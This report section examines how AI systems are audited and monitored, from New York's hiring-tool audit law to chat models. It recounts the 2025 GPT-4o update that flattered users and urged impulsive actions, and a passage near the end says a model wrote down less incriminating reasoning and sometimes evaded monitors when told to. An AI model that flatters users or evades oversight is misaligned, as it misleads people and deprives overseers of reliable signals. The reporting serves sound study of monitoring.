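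The rule lets auditors leave out the impact ratio of any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, as long as they publish its size and selection rate and justify the omission. The cut-off depends on the group's share of the data, not its size, so in another of the city's examples, with 168 applicants, a group of four is too large to leave out. With 50,000 applicants, an auditor could omit a group of 900, which is big enough for a reliable estimate. A better approach would be to publish a range next to every ratio and combine several years of data for small groups, provided the tool has not changed. The rule also lets employers pool their data, but a tool that looks fair across ten employers may still be unfair at one of them.

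### Equal error rates

Selection rates show what share of each group a tool selects, but not whether it selected the right applicants. Comparing error rates between groups is another way to judge fairness, but it requires a label for each applicant, such as whether they would do the job well. In this invented example, the impact ratio is exactly 1.

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 1,000 | 1,000 |
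| Suitable applicants | 500 | 500 |
| Selected | 400 | 400 |
| Suitable applicants among those selected | 360 | 260 |
| Share of suitable applicants rejected | 28% | 48% |
| Share of unsuitable applicants selected | 8% | 28% |

A hiring tool can reject suitable women much more often than suitable men without a bias audit under Local Law 144 revealing it. Conversely, if a driving job requires a licence that 40% of male and 30% of female applicants hold, a tool that selects exactly the licence holders makes no errors but has an impact ratio of 0.75. Whenever suitable applicants are more common in one group, a tool with equal error rates will select that group more often, unless its choices are no better than random. An employer therefore generally cannot equalise both selection rates and error rates, and has to decide which matters more for the job.

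Error rates are also harder to monitor. An employer learns how well the people it hired perform, usually after some months, but never learns how the rejected applicants would have done. The performance label may also be biased if it comes from a manager's rating. An employer could interview a small random sample of the applicants the tool rejects. This costs less than the bank's equivalent, which is lending to people it expects to default, but an interview is only a rough substitute for job performance.

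### Changes between audits

As the first section showed, errors can rise for a minority while overall accuracy stays the same. Measuring accuracy separately for each group would reveal this, but would miss some losses of fairness. Suppose 500 of 1,000 female applicants are suitable. A tool wrongly rejects 50 of them and wrongly selects 50 unsuitable ones, so it is 90% accurate and selects 500 women. After an update, it wrongly rejects 100 and wrongly selects none. Its accuracy for women is still 90%, but it now selects only 400. If it continues to select half of the men, the impact ratio has fallen from 1 to 0.8.

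A yearly audit may find such a change late or not at all. Suppose a tool selects 40% of men all year. It selects 40% of women for nine months and then, after an update, 28%. The impact ratio for the last three months is 0.70, but an audit of the whole year's data gives 0.93. Neither the law nor the rule explicitly requires a new audit after an update.

The computer scientist Thomas Henzinger and co-authors have designed monitors that update a fairness estimate after every decision. *Algorithmic Fairness* (2025) defines such a monitor as a function that reads the outcomes so far and returns an interval that contains the fairness measure with high confidence. For a gap in selection rates, it could work as follows:

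1. The employer chooses δ, the acceptable probability that the interval is wrong, such as 5%.
2. After each decision, the monitor updates the number of applicants and selections in that person's group.
3. It calculates each group's selection rate and a margin of error. *Monitoring of Static Fairness* (2025) gets the margin from a concentration inequality, a formula that limits how far an estimate is likely to stray from the true value.
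4. It subtracts one group's interval from the other's to get an interval for the gap, an approach that *Runtime Monitoring of Dynamic Fairness Properties* (2023) also uses.

If decisions are independent, Hoeffding's inequality gives each group's selection rate a margin of error of √[ln(4/δ)/(2n)], where n is the number of applicants in the group and δ is the accepted probability of error. With δ = 0.05, 1,000 men and 1,000 women, the margin is 4.7 percentage points for each group. If the tool selected 40% of the men and 30% of the women, the gap is between about 0.6 and 19.4 points, which is just enough evidence of a difference. With 100 of each, the same rates give an interval from about −20 to 40 points. These intervals are roughly twice as wide as those from the ordinary test, because the inequality holds for any sample size and any selection rate.

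The guarantee also depends on when the employer checks the monitor. A "pointwise sound" monitor has a 95% chance of being right at any one moment chosen in advance. A "uniformly sound" monitor, like the sequential test in the section on loan models, has a 95% chance of being right at all moments at once. An employer that checks continuously needs the uniform guarantee, which requires wider intervals. In a simple version, which divides the allowed chance of error, δ, among all possible sample sizes, a gap of ten percentage points would not be distinguishable from zero until each group had about 4,200 applicants. More refined formulas need fewer applicants, but a small employer would still wait a long time.

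Some hiring tools learn from recruiters' choices, so one decision can affect later ones. *Monitoring Algorithmic Fairness under Partial Observations* (2023) allows for this dependence and finds that the longer a system's past keeps affecting it, the longer a monitor must run to reach the same precision. A monitor that averages over all decisions since launch understates a recent change, as the yearly audit does. *Runtime Monitoring of Dynamic Fairness Properties* instead estimates fairness as it changes over time. Such monitors require assumptions about how the system can change, and their guarantees fail if those assumptions are wrong.

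### When employers do not record group membership

All these measures require the employer to know each applicant's group. Many employers don't record applicants' race and gender, according to PYMNTS's *Cornell University Finds Few Companies Disclosing AI Influence on Hiring*.

The employer can ask applicants to volunteer their sex and race and keep the answers from recruiters. Some applicants will decline, and they may differ from those who answer. In one of the city's examples, the calculations exclude 250 applicants whose sex or race is unknown and give an impact ratio of 0.98 for women. If all 250 were women and the tool had selected only 50 of them, the true ratio would be 0.88. Auditors have to publish the number of unknowns, but they don't have to publish how much those applicants could change the results.

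Another option is to guess each person's group from a proxy, such as their surname or address. Random errors in these guesses make the groups' selection rates look more alike than they are. Suppose a tool selects 40% of group A and 30% of group B, the groups are the same size, and the proxy is right 80% of the time for both. Of the applicants the proxy places in group A, 80% belong to A and 20% to B, so their selection rate is 38%. The rate for those it places in B is 32%. The measured ratio is therefore 0.84, above four fifths, although the true ratio is 0.75. An employer that knew the proxy's accuracy could correct for this by dividing the measured gap of six points by 0.6, which gives the true gap of ten.

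The correction works only if the proxy's mistakes are unrelated to selection. Suppose a tool selects 40% of white applicants, 30% of Black applicants who live in mostly Black neighbourhoods and 40% of Black applicants who live elsewhere. Half of the Black applicants live in each kind of area, so their true selection rate is 35% and the true ratio is 0.875. A proxy based on address counts those who live elsewhere as white, which exaggerates the difference by giving a ratio of 0.75.

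New York does not allow auditors to use inferred or imputed group data. This avoids both kinds of error, but it leaves employers without records to rely on test data or on data from other employers. An employer may use other employers' data only if it has never used the tool or has given the auditor its own past data. The city sets no requirements for test data beyond an explanation of their source. An auditor could, for example, submit pairs of invented applications that differ only in the applicant's name. This would reveal whether the tool reacts to names, but not whether it penalises career breaks, which may be more common among women. (The EU AI Act includes a legal basis for using sensitive data to detect bias.)

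### What Local Law 144 covers and requires

The law applies only to tools that "substantially assist or replace" human judgement in screening. Under the city's rule, a tool does this if the employer relies only on its output, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. An employer that gives a tool's score and a recruiter's rating 40% each, and a written test 20%, could argue that its tool is exempt because the score does not outweigh the rating.

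The law covers jobs based at least partly in a New York office, remote jobs attached to such an office, and employment agencies in the city. It does not apply when an employer searches a bank of résumés for people to invite to apply. The required calculations cover sex and race or ethnicity but not age or disability. The employer is responsible for ensuring that the tool has been audited, even if only the supplier understands how the tool works.

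The law and rule specify the audit in detail, defining the groups, the formulas and who counts as an independent auditor. An auditor may not have helped to develop or use the tool, or have a financial interest in the employer or supplier. The employer must publish the results before using the tool. It must also tell candidates who live in the city, at least ten business days in advance, that it will use the tool and which characteristics the tool will assess. The notice must explain how to request another selection process, but the employer does not have to provide one.

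Local Law 144 sets no pass mark, requires no checks between yearly audits and does not tell employers what to do about a bad result. An employer could publish an impact ratio of 0.4 and keep using the tool without breaking the law, although the city's guidance warns that this might break other laws against discrimination. Local Law 144 therefore requires measurement but not monitoring, because no result obliges anyone to act. For *Auditing Work*, Groves, Metcalf and colleagues interviewed 16 experts and practitioners and concluded that the law had not created an effective auditing regime, partly because it left key terms unclear.

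### Compliance and enforcement

Few employers have published audits. For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 student investigators checked 391 employers and found 18 audit reports (5% of employers) and 13 notices (3%). In *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues searched for every audit made public between July 2023 and early November 2024. They found 116 and reported extensive difficulty identifying them.

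These figures do not show how many employers broke the law. Some may not use such tools, and others say that theirs fall outside the definition. Outsiders usually cannot check, so the earlier study reports "null compliance" rather than violations. Some employers stopped using the tools because of the law, according to Columbia News Service's *City’s Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back*. Whether that helped applicants depends on whether the recruiters who replaced the tools were any fairer.

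An employer can be fined up to $500 for a first violation and between $500 and $1,500 for each later one. Each day of use without a valid audit is a separate violation, so a full year could cost about $546,000. Each missing notice is also a separate violation. These fines could deter many employers if they expected DCWP to find out about violations.

The New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) has relied mainly on complaints. Applicants can report an employer that has no audit, no published summary or no notice, according to DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*. But in its guidance the city also asks for the tool's name and type, which an applicant who received no notice is unlikely to know. Applicants who do receive a notice may not benefit either, because Consumer Reports' *New Research* found that job seekers cannot be expected to find or use the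 published information.

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called enforcement by New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The Comptroller's staff made test calls about hiring tools to 311, the city's information line, and 75% of the calls never reached DCWP. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that one caller was told to complain to the employer in question.

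The Comptroller's staff also repeated DCWP's review of 32 companies and found at least 17 potential violations, some involving doubts about auditors' independence and the data used. DCWP had found only one problem. It had not used its own workbook for such reviews or consulted the city's technology office. All 32 companies had published audits, so the comparison does not cover employers that had published none, among whom violations may be more common.

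DCWP replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that it relied on complaints because its resources were limited. In June 2025, then-commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga had told a city council committee that the department was not an expert in AI or discrimination and had received no new resources for the law (*Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*, 2025). Mayuga also said that there had been few complaints, which is weak evidence of compliance if most calls go to the wrong place.

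DCWP accepted 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised to route complaints properly, check that audits take place each year and ask employers to demonstrate their tools. But it declined to study why complaints were so rare, to look for violations beyond those raised in complaints, or to investigate all the potential violations that the Comptroller had found.

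Enforcement may become stricter under a new commissioner, Sam Levine, who previously led consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. The mayor has increased DCWP's budget and staff, and the department has a new research and analytics division, according to WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026). The law firm advises companies to list their automated hiring tools now. The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* reported in October 2026 that Levine's AI strategy emphasises enforcing existing laws. More inspectors could find missing audits, but Local Law 144 would still not allow them to fine an employer for a poor impact ratio.

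### Other routes of enforcement

Colorado passed a broader law in 2024 to fill some of these gaps. The original version covered important decisions in several fields, including employment, lending and healthcare. Companies that used high-risk systems had to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination, review each system every year and report any discrimination they found to the state attorney general. Only the attorney general could enforce the law, which set no numeric limit on differences between groups. In 2025 the legislature postponed the law's start from February to June 2026, and its content remained in dispute during 2026.

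Applicants can also sue. In *Mobley v. Workday*, Derek Mobley, who is Black, over 40 and disabled, alleges that Workday's software discriminated against him, according to WSB-TV's *Workday faces lawsuit over AI bias in job application screenings* (2026). Workday denies the allegations. Local Law 144 audits would not have measured the effects of age or disability. Mobley is suing Workday as the software's supplier, and the New York law does not require suppliers to arrange audits.

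A lawsuit can force a company to disclose selection data that it would never publish, and can lead to damages or a change in the tool. Applicants can rarely prove that anyone intended a model to discriminate, so much depends on whether the law recognises disparate impact. Burrows (2026), a former chair of the federal Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, considers disparate impact one of the few existing means of holding employers to account for automated decisions, and warns in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* that the Trump administration is attacking it. Private plaintiffs can still use disparate impact because it is part of the Civil Rights Act, but they have to find the money and evidence themselves.

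State law may offer another route. At a hearing in June 2026, the judge in the Workday case questioned the company's "odd" argument that California's civil rights laws did not apply, according to Law360's *Workday Position In AI Bias Suit May Boomerang, Judge Says*. That month the judge refused to dismiss discrimination claims against Workday, as Sellers reported in *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice* (2026). Mobley first sued in 2023, and three years later the court had not decided whether the software discriminated.

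## The 2025 GPT-4o update and the monitoring of chat models

An auditor can count and compare the scores that a loan model or hiring tool produces, but a chat model produces text, and its developer may not have a measure for what goes wrong. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users and agreed with them too readily, a fault known as sycophancy. It also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The company's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, put the number of people using ChatGPT each week at about 500 million.

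### How the update reached users

OpenAI trains its chat models partly by reinforcement learning, in which reward signals score the model's replies and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. The April update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. This change and several others had each looked useful alone, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

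OpenAI tested the update in three ways before releasing it. The results of its offline tests, which put prepared questions to the model, generally looked good, but none of the offline tests used to approve releases measured sycophancy. In an A/B test, which gives the new version to a small share of users and compares them with the rest, users liked the update. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released the update because users had liked it.

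| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| 24–25 April | OpenAI releases the update |
| 25–27 April | Users complain of flattery while staff watch feedback and early usage |
| 27 April | OpenAI decides to withdraw the update and changes the system prompt late that night as a stopgap |
| 28 April | OpenAI starts restoring an earlier version, which takes about 24 hours |
| 29 April | OpenAI publishes its first account |
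| 2 May | OpenAI publishes its second, longer account |

OpenAI wrote that its testers had not explicitly flagged sycophancy. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation, gives a different account, based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. It reports that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found the new version too eager to validate users. Three employees said that the team had opened a chat channel to discuss the version's sycophancy. If that is right, staff had identified the fault before release but could not stop the release.

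The A/B test was poorly suited to detecting this fault. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that users in the test preferred the new version's replies and were more likely to come back each day. Flattery can raise both measures, so a larger test would only have made the wrong conclusion look more certain. A small test also provides little evidence about rare harm. OpenAI later estimated that 0.07% of its users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania in a given week. A test with 10,000 typical users would include about seven such people, too few to show whether an update had made their conversations worse.

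Restoring the earlier version did not fully solve the problem. OpenAI went back to a version from late March, although its chief executive, Sam Altman, had said that "the last couple of" updates were too sycophantic. The company wanted to keep the March version's gains in maths, science and coding. A team that compared April's replies with March's would have measured only the additional flattery, because the March replies were already too flattering.

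### Whether OpenAI kept its promises

OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a release, even when A/B tests look good. It also promised to give more weight to expert testers' judgement, let some volunteers try new versions early, and announce even small updates along with their known limitations.

OpenAI did start to measure sycophancy. Its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the safety document for the model that replaced GPT-4o that August, reports that the sycophancy score on a fixed set of conversations fell from 0.145 to 0.052. In early A/B tests, sycophantic replies were 69% less common among free users and 75% less common among paying users. OpenAI had also used a sycophancy score as a reward in training. Models usually do well on measures they are trained on, so the A/B results are better evidence than the score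 on the fixed set. But OpenAI called the A/B results preliminary and did not publish the underlying rates.

Some outside evidence supports this. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that psychiatrists at Stanford University and the non-profit Common Sense Media found GPT-5 better than GPT-4o at detecting mental health problems, but that it could not pick up harmful patterns over a long conversation. On at least one occasion, OpenAI also kept its promise to explain smaller updates. Its *Addendum to the GPT-5 system card* compares the default model of 15 August with an update released on 3 October and introduces new test sets, including one for emotional reliance on the chatbot.

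The promise to block releases is much harder to check, because a company has little reason to announce a version it never released. OpenAI's commercial incentives have not changed. In October 2025 the head of ChatGPT warned staff that users were not connecting with the safer model, and an accompanying memo set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year.

### Three faults at Anthropic

A chat model can also get worse without being changed. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, published in September 2025, describes three faults in the systems that run its Claude models.

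The first began on 5 August, when a routing error sent about 0.8% of requests for the model Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer texts. On 29 August, a routine change in how Anthropic spread the load between servers made this worse, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, 16% of Sonnet 4 requests were affected. About 30% of the people using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one message misrouted. If a user's request went to the wrong server, their next one was likely to go there too, so the harm was concentrated on some users.

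The second fault, introduced on 25 August, occasionally inserted Thai or Chinese characters into English replies or caused obvious errors in computer code. The third also dated from late August. A compiler, the software that translates programs for a particular chip, sometimes caused the model to skip the most probable next word. Anthropic did not say what share of requests these two faults affected. It fixed or rolled back most of the affected systems between 2 and 16 September.

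Users began complaining in early August, but Anthropic could not at first distinguish their reports from the usual complaints. Its evaluations did not detect the decline, partly because Claude often still reaches a good answer after an isolated mistake. Privacy rules also limited engineers' access to the conversations that had gone wrong.

An average can easily hide such a fault. Suppose a model answers 90% of test questions correctly when they are routed properly and 60% when they are misrouted. If 0.8% of requests are misrouted, overall accuracy falls by 0.24 percentage points, and the company would need about 120,000 test questions for an 80% chance of detecting the drop. If 16% are misrouted, it would need fewer than 400. The company would not detect the fault, even with 120,000 questions, if it ran them on a test server that did not have the routing error. Anthropic therefore promised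 to run quality tests continuously on the systems that serve its customers, and to develop tests that distinguish more reliably between working and broken versions.

### Why text is harder to monitor than a loan score

A lender can check a prediction of default against whether the borrower repaid, but a question to a chatbot can have many good answers. One user mockingly asked the April version of GPT-4o whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and it replied that the idea "has potential". A good reply could have been a joke, a list of likely costs or a blunt no. These replies would have almost no words in common, so a program cannot check a reply by comparing its wording with a single reference answer.

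A chat model's replies also vary because it usually chooses each word partly at random, so it can answer the same question correctly once and incorrectly the next time, even if the system hasn't changed. Practitioners at the NIST workshops mentioned in the first section raised concerns about this variability and about privacy. A monitoring team has to ask each question several times or use many questions. With 500 questions and an accuracy of about 90%, the margin of error is 2.6 percentage points, and two tests on separate samples of that size can differ by 3.7 points through chance alone. Using the same questions both times reduces this noise but doesn't remove it.

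Finally, a chatbot's responses usually don't receive labels, even after a delay. For example, a developer rarely learns whether someone took the chatbot's advice to leave a job, or how that turned out. Developers therefore rely on substitutes, each of which can mislead them.

### User feedback and fixed tests

User feedback is the easiest substitute to collect, and users drew attention to both GPT-4o's flattery and Anthropic's faults. But few people rate replies, those who do may not be typical, and a rating records whether the user liked the reply, not whether it was true or good for them. Ratings also become less useful as a check once the developer uses them as a reward in training. Complaints also rise for unrelated reasons, such as a viral post, so they are best treated as a reason to investigate.

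Fixed tests use the same questions for each version, so the results are easier to compare. They detect only faults someone thought to test for, and they become uninformative once every version scores close to 100%. In 2025 OpenAI said its standard test for forbidden content had reached this point and replaced it with harder conversations. The harder test can show which model does better on difficult cases, but not how often a typical user will get a bad reply.

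OpenAI estimates how often a new model would violate its policies by replaying past conversations with the new model, after removing identifying details. The *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* estimates that 99.9534% of the model's outputs would comply with the company's harassment policy, leaving 466 violations per million outputs before any other safeguards. The estimate uses conversations that people had with an older model, GPT-5.2 Thinking. The true rate will differ if people ask the new model for different things or respond differently to its replies, which is a case of covariate shift, as in the loan example.

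A low score can also come from a fault in the test. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* reports a score of 0.868 for handling hateful content and traces it to requests to translate hateful text, which OpenAI's policies allow. A team that acted on the score alone might have trained the model to refuse legitimate translations.

### The prime-number test of 2023

The best-known example of a misleading fixed test comes from Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023). *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 on several tasks, including deciding whether a number is prime. The first version of the study used 500 numbers, and GPT-4's accuracy fell from 97.6% to 2.4%, as Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* reported.

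All 500 numbers were prime. In a response titled *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor pointed out that a model could therefore score 100% by always answering "prime". They tested 500 composite (non-prime) numbers and found that the March version nearly always called them prime and the June version nearly always called them composite. In their view, the model had changed its default guess without losing any ability. Chen and colleagues then revised their study to include 500 composite numbers.

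| | 500 primes only | 500 primes and 500 composites |
|---|---|---|
| Always answering "prime" | 100% | 50% |
| Always answering "composite" | 0% | 50% |
| GPT-4, March 2023 | 97.6% | 84.0% |
| GPT-4, June 2023 | 2.4% | 51.1% |

The June version did no better than guessing on the balanced test and answered "composite" 98.7% of the time. The March version scored 84%, well above chance, but the choice of composites matters here too. If it still recognised 97.6% of the primes, it must have classified about 70% of the composites correctly. Chen and colleagues drew these at random between 1,000 and 20,000, where about 67% of composite numbers end in an even digit or a 5 and are easy to spot. Narayanan and Kapoor had removed every number with a factor below 30. Both results fit a model that recognised the easy composites and called most of the others prime.

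The model's behaviour had still changed. Chen and colleagues had told it to reason step by step, but the June version mostly did not, and its average reply fell from 638 characters in March to 4. Its accuracy also fell from 83.6% to 35.2% on a second arithmetic task whose answer was a count, so a change in how it guessed between yes and no could not explain that fall. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that such changes can break a product built on the model, even if a different prompt would restore the old performance. A business that monitors a chat model should therefore run its own prompts, include cases with every possible answer, and compare the model's score with the score from always giving the same answer.

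### Models that grade other models

People can read only a tiny fraction of a chatbot's replies, so developers use another language model as a grader. The grader receives the conversation and a written criterion, such as "Does the reply praise the user's idea without good reason?", and returns a score. Developers can use it on both fixed tests and live conversations.

Models used as graders make mistakes. OpenAI used a model with web access to check the facts in GPT-5's replies, and its judgments matched those of human reviewers on 75% of claims. Among the disagreements, OpenAI found that the grader tended to catch more real errors than the reviewers did. This supports using the grader, but it also means the human labels were an unreliable standard for judging it.

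Even with an accurate grader, a change in the rate of a rare fault can go unnoticed. Suppose a grader catches 90% of sycophantic replies and wrongly flags 5% of the others.

| True share of sycophantic replies | Correctly flagged | Wrongly flagged | Total flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.8% | 4.9% | 6.7% |
| 4% | 3.6% | 4.8% | 8.4% |

Sycophancy has doubled, but the measured rate has risen by only a quarter. A developer that knows the grader's error rates can correct for this, much as an employer can correct for errors in a proxy for applicants' groups. The developer could also have people label a small random sample and use the labels to adjust the grader's results, as in the work by Zhang and colleagues described in the section on loan models.

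The grader needs monitoring as well. If a company replaces its grader with a newer model, the scores can change while the chatbot stays the same. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns against directly comparing scores from different system cards for a similar reason. Running both graders for a while would show how much of a change in scores comes from the grader.

### Clio and the analysis of real conversations

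Tests and graders look for faults that someone has already described. Anthropic built Clio, a system for analysing large numbers of conversations, partly to find problems that nobody expected. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, explain how it works:

1. A language model summarises each conversation, for example by stating what the user asked for, and leaves out private details.
2. Clio converts the summaries into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, and groups similar ones into clusters.
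3. Another model gives each cluster a title and a short description. Clio drops clusters with too few conversations or accounts, and a final check removes any description that contains private information.
4. Clio arranges the clusters in a hierarchy, so staff can browse from broad topics to narrow ones without reading the conversations.

Analyzing 100,000 conversations with Clio cost about $49. In a test on 19,476 artificial conversations with known topics, Clio assigned 94% to the right category, compared with 5% for random guessing. Accuracy may be lower on real conversations, which often mix topics or contain sarcasm.

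Anthropic has used Clio to find abuse that was not visible in single conversations. In one cluster, many accounts requested search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single request broke the rules, but Anthropic found that the accounts were working together and banned them. Anthropic also used Clio to find errors in its safety filters, which had wrongly flagged advice on job applications and statistics for Dungeons & Dragons monsters, and had missed some translations of sexually explicit text. For safety investigations like these, Anthropic switches off the minimum cluster size and the final privacy check, and authorised staff can trace results to individual accounts.

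Tamkin and colleagues warn that Clio is not useful for finding a single case of extreme misuse and cannot prove that a behaviour is absent. Its results also depend on what staff ask about the conversations. Clusters based on what users asked for would probably not have revealed GPT-4o's flattery, because the fault was in the replies. Staff would have needed to ask how the model responded to people's ideas.

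The results also depend on how the question is worded. In 2026 Anthropic let three outside research groups use Clio, by then renamed Anthropic Insights, to study about 250,000 conversations each. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) reports that some questions worked well on a public set of conversations but produced misleading categories on conversations with Claude. Such errors were hard to catch because nobody could read the underlying conversations. *CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) showed in a test on a local copy of Clio that private information can still leak into its summaries despite the privacy protections.

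### When a model acts in many steps

An agent may take dozens of steps to complete a task, so small losses of quality add up. If each of 50 steps has a 99% chance of being right, and a single error ruins the task, the agent succeeds 61% of the time. At 98% per step, the success rate falls to 36%. Real agents correct some of their own errors, so the effect is usually smaller, but a decline too slight to notice in single replies can still matter a lot in long tasks.

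Some faults appear only in long tasks. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, from April 2026, describes a change meant to delete old reasoning once when a user returned after more than an hour. A bug made the system delete it again at every later turn, so Claude kept working without the reasoning behind its earlier choices. The change passed human and automated code reviews and several kinds of tests, and a test that grades one reply in a fresh conversation could not have found the bug.

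The same account describes two other changes that made Claude Code worse. In March, Anthropic reduced the default amount of reasoning after its tests had suggested that quality would drop only slightly. In April, it told the model to write less, after weeks of testing had shown no decline. A broader set of tests later showed a 3% drop, and Anthropic withdrew the instruction. These problems came seven months after the company promised more sensitive tests, and users again noticed them before its evaluations detected them. Anthropic now promises to run a broad set of tests on every change to Claude Code's system prompt, and to slow the release of changes that might reduce quality.

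Monitoring an agent also means checking what it did before answering. A grader given only the final reply would have approved the first section's bank agent, despite the stray administrator password. OpenAI's tests for GPT-6 Astra score actions as well as replies. The company also monitors all external use in which the model operates software tools, for behaviour that conflicts with what its developers or users intended.

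Part of this monitoring relies on the model's written reasoning, which Astra can control better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI found that Astra was less likely to write down incriminating information and could sometimes evade monitors when told to. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. OpenAI's other tests also suggest that Astra behaves better, but the drop in flags is weaker evidence of this because Astra is harder to monitor.

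### Duties under the EU code and California's SB 53

OpenAI and Anthropic chose to publish these accounts. Developers of the most powerful models now have some legal duties to report incidents, though these mainly cover far more serious harm.

The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to track serious incidents and report them without undue delay to the European Commission's AI Office. The Act presumes that a model poses such risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Separate duties apply to high-risk systems, such as hiring tools. The duties for general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025, but providers of models already on the market by then, such as GPT-4o, have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

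A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, explains how providers can meet these duties. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. Providers that don't sign must show another way that they comply with the Act. The safety chapter calls for monitoring after release and suggests methods such as user feedback, rewards for people who report faults, and privacy-preserving analysis of logs. Providers can choose their own measures and alarm thresholds, but the chapter sets deadlines for the first report of an incident, counted from when the provider learns that its model was involved.

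| Serious incident | First report within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the model | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights law | 15 days |

The provider then sends updates at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine providers up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

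California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, requires developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, or to alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Such incidents include harm from a catastrophic risk, loss of control of a model that causes death or injury, and a model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely. The law defines a catastrophe as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage, by certain means such as a weapon or a cyberattack.

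Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, including how they identify and respond to critical safety incidents. The state attorney general can seek up to $1 million from them for each violation.

| | EU code and AI Act | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | General-purpose models with systemic risk; deaths and serious harm, including to one person | The largest models; mainly catastrophic risks |
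| Detail | Methods of monitoring and exact reporting deadlines, but no quality measures or alarm thresholds | Exact reporting deadlines; the developer describes its own procedures |
| Enforceability | The code is voluntary, but the Act is binding, with fines of up to 3% of turnover or €15 million | Binding, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation for large developers |

Neither set of rules would normally require a company to report worse programming advice, like that caused by Anthropic's faults, or flattery alone. The EU rules could require a report if a sycophantic model contributed to a user's death or serious mental health crisis and the company learned of the model's role. A single such death would usually not count as a critical safety incident under SB 53. At the time of the April 2025 update, OpenAI was unlikely to learn of its model's role in such cases, because its investigators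 looked for fraud, foreign influence and child exploitation but not for signs of self-harm or distress, as Hill and Valentino-DeVries report. OpenAI has since begun to search for discussions of suicide and self-harm. Its promise to block releases over sycophancy is voluntary, and breaking it would not in itself violate SB 53 or the EU code.

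## Engineering guidance from researchers and companies

The EU code and SB 53 set deadlines for reporting incidents but leave developers to decide what to measure. Researchers and technology companies have written guidance to help engineers decide. Much of it comes from CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, whose researchers began by asking engineers how they dealt with ethical problems in AI.

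### What engineers wanted in 2021

For *Software Engineering for Responsible AI* (2021), Lu, Zhu and colleagues interviewed 21 scientists and engineers at a national science agency between February and April 2021. Ten worked mainly in computer science, six in health and biosecurity, and five on land and water. Twelve led a team or group. Before each interview, the researchers gave the participant a summary of Australia's eight voluntary AI ethics principles, which include fairness, reliability, privacy and contestability (people's ability to challenge a decision). The three interviewers came from different fields, and the median interview lasted 37 minutes. The researchers then sorted the responses by principle and looked for recurring ideas.

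An interview study found a "strong desire" to keep checking deployed systems against ethical requirements, but limited guidance on how to do it. One interviewee wanted technology to warn clients who were still within a limit but slowly approaching it. Another said a disease model built on ten-year-old data should at least be recalibrated.

The interviews also suggest why such checks were rare. Teams often left out ethical requirements or stated them as broad aims, such as helping the environment by forecasting grass yields. A team can't monitor an aim like that until it is turned into a measure with a limit. Teams also tended to assess ethical risks only once during development.

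The study is weaker evidence of how widespread the demand for monitoring was. Lu and colleagues counted the interviews that touched on each principle, from 19 for reliability and safety to three for human-centred values, but did not report how many interviewees wanted monitoring. The interviewees had volunteered or been recommended by colleagues, and they had just received a list of ethical principles. Most worked on research projects, not commercial products. At least one said "we shouldn't really care about" whether a system works in ten years.

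### CSIRO's continuous validator

*Responsible AI Pattern Catalogue* (Lu, Zhu and colleagues, 2023), by researchers at CSIRO, collects patterns, which in software engineering are reusable solutions to common problems. It draws on 205 academic sources and 69 sources from companies, governments and other organisations. CSIRO's online version covers how organisations govern AI, how teams develop it and what they build into the product. Each entry describes a problem, a solution, its benefits and drawbacks, and known uses.

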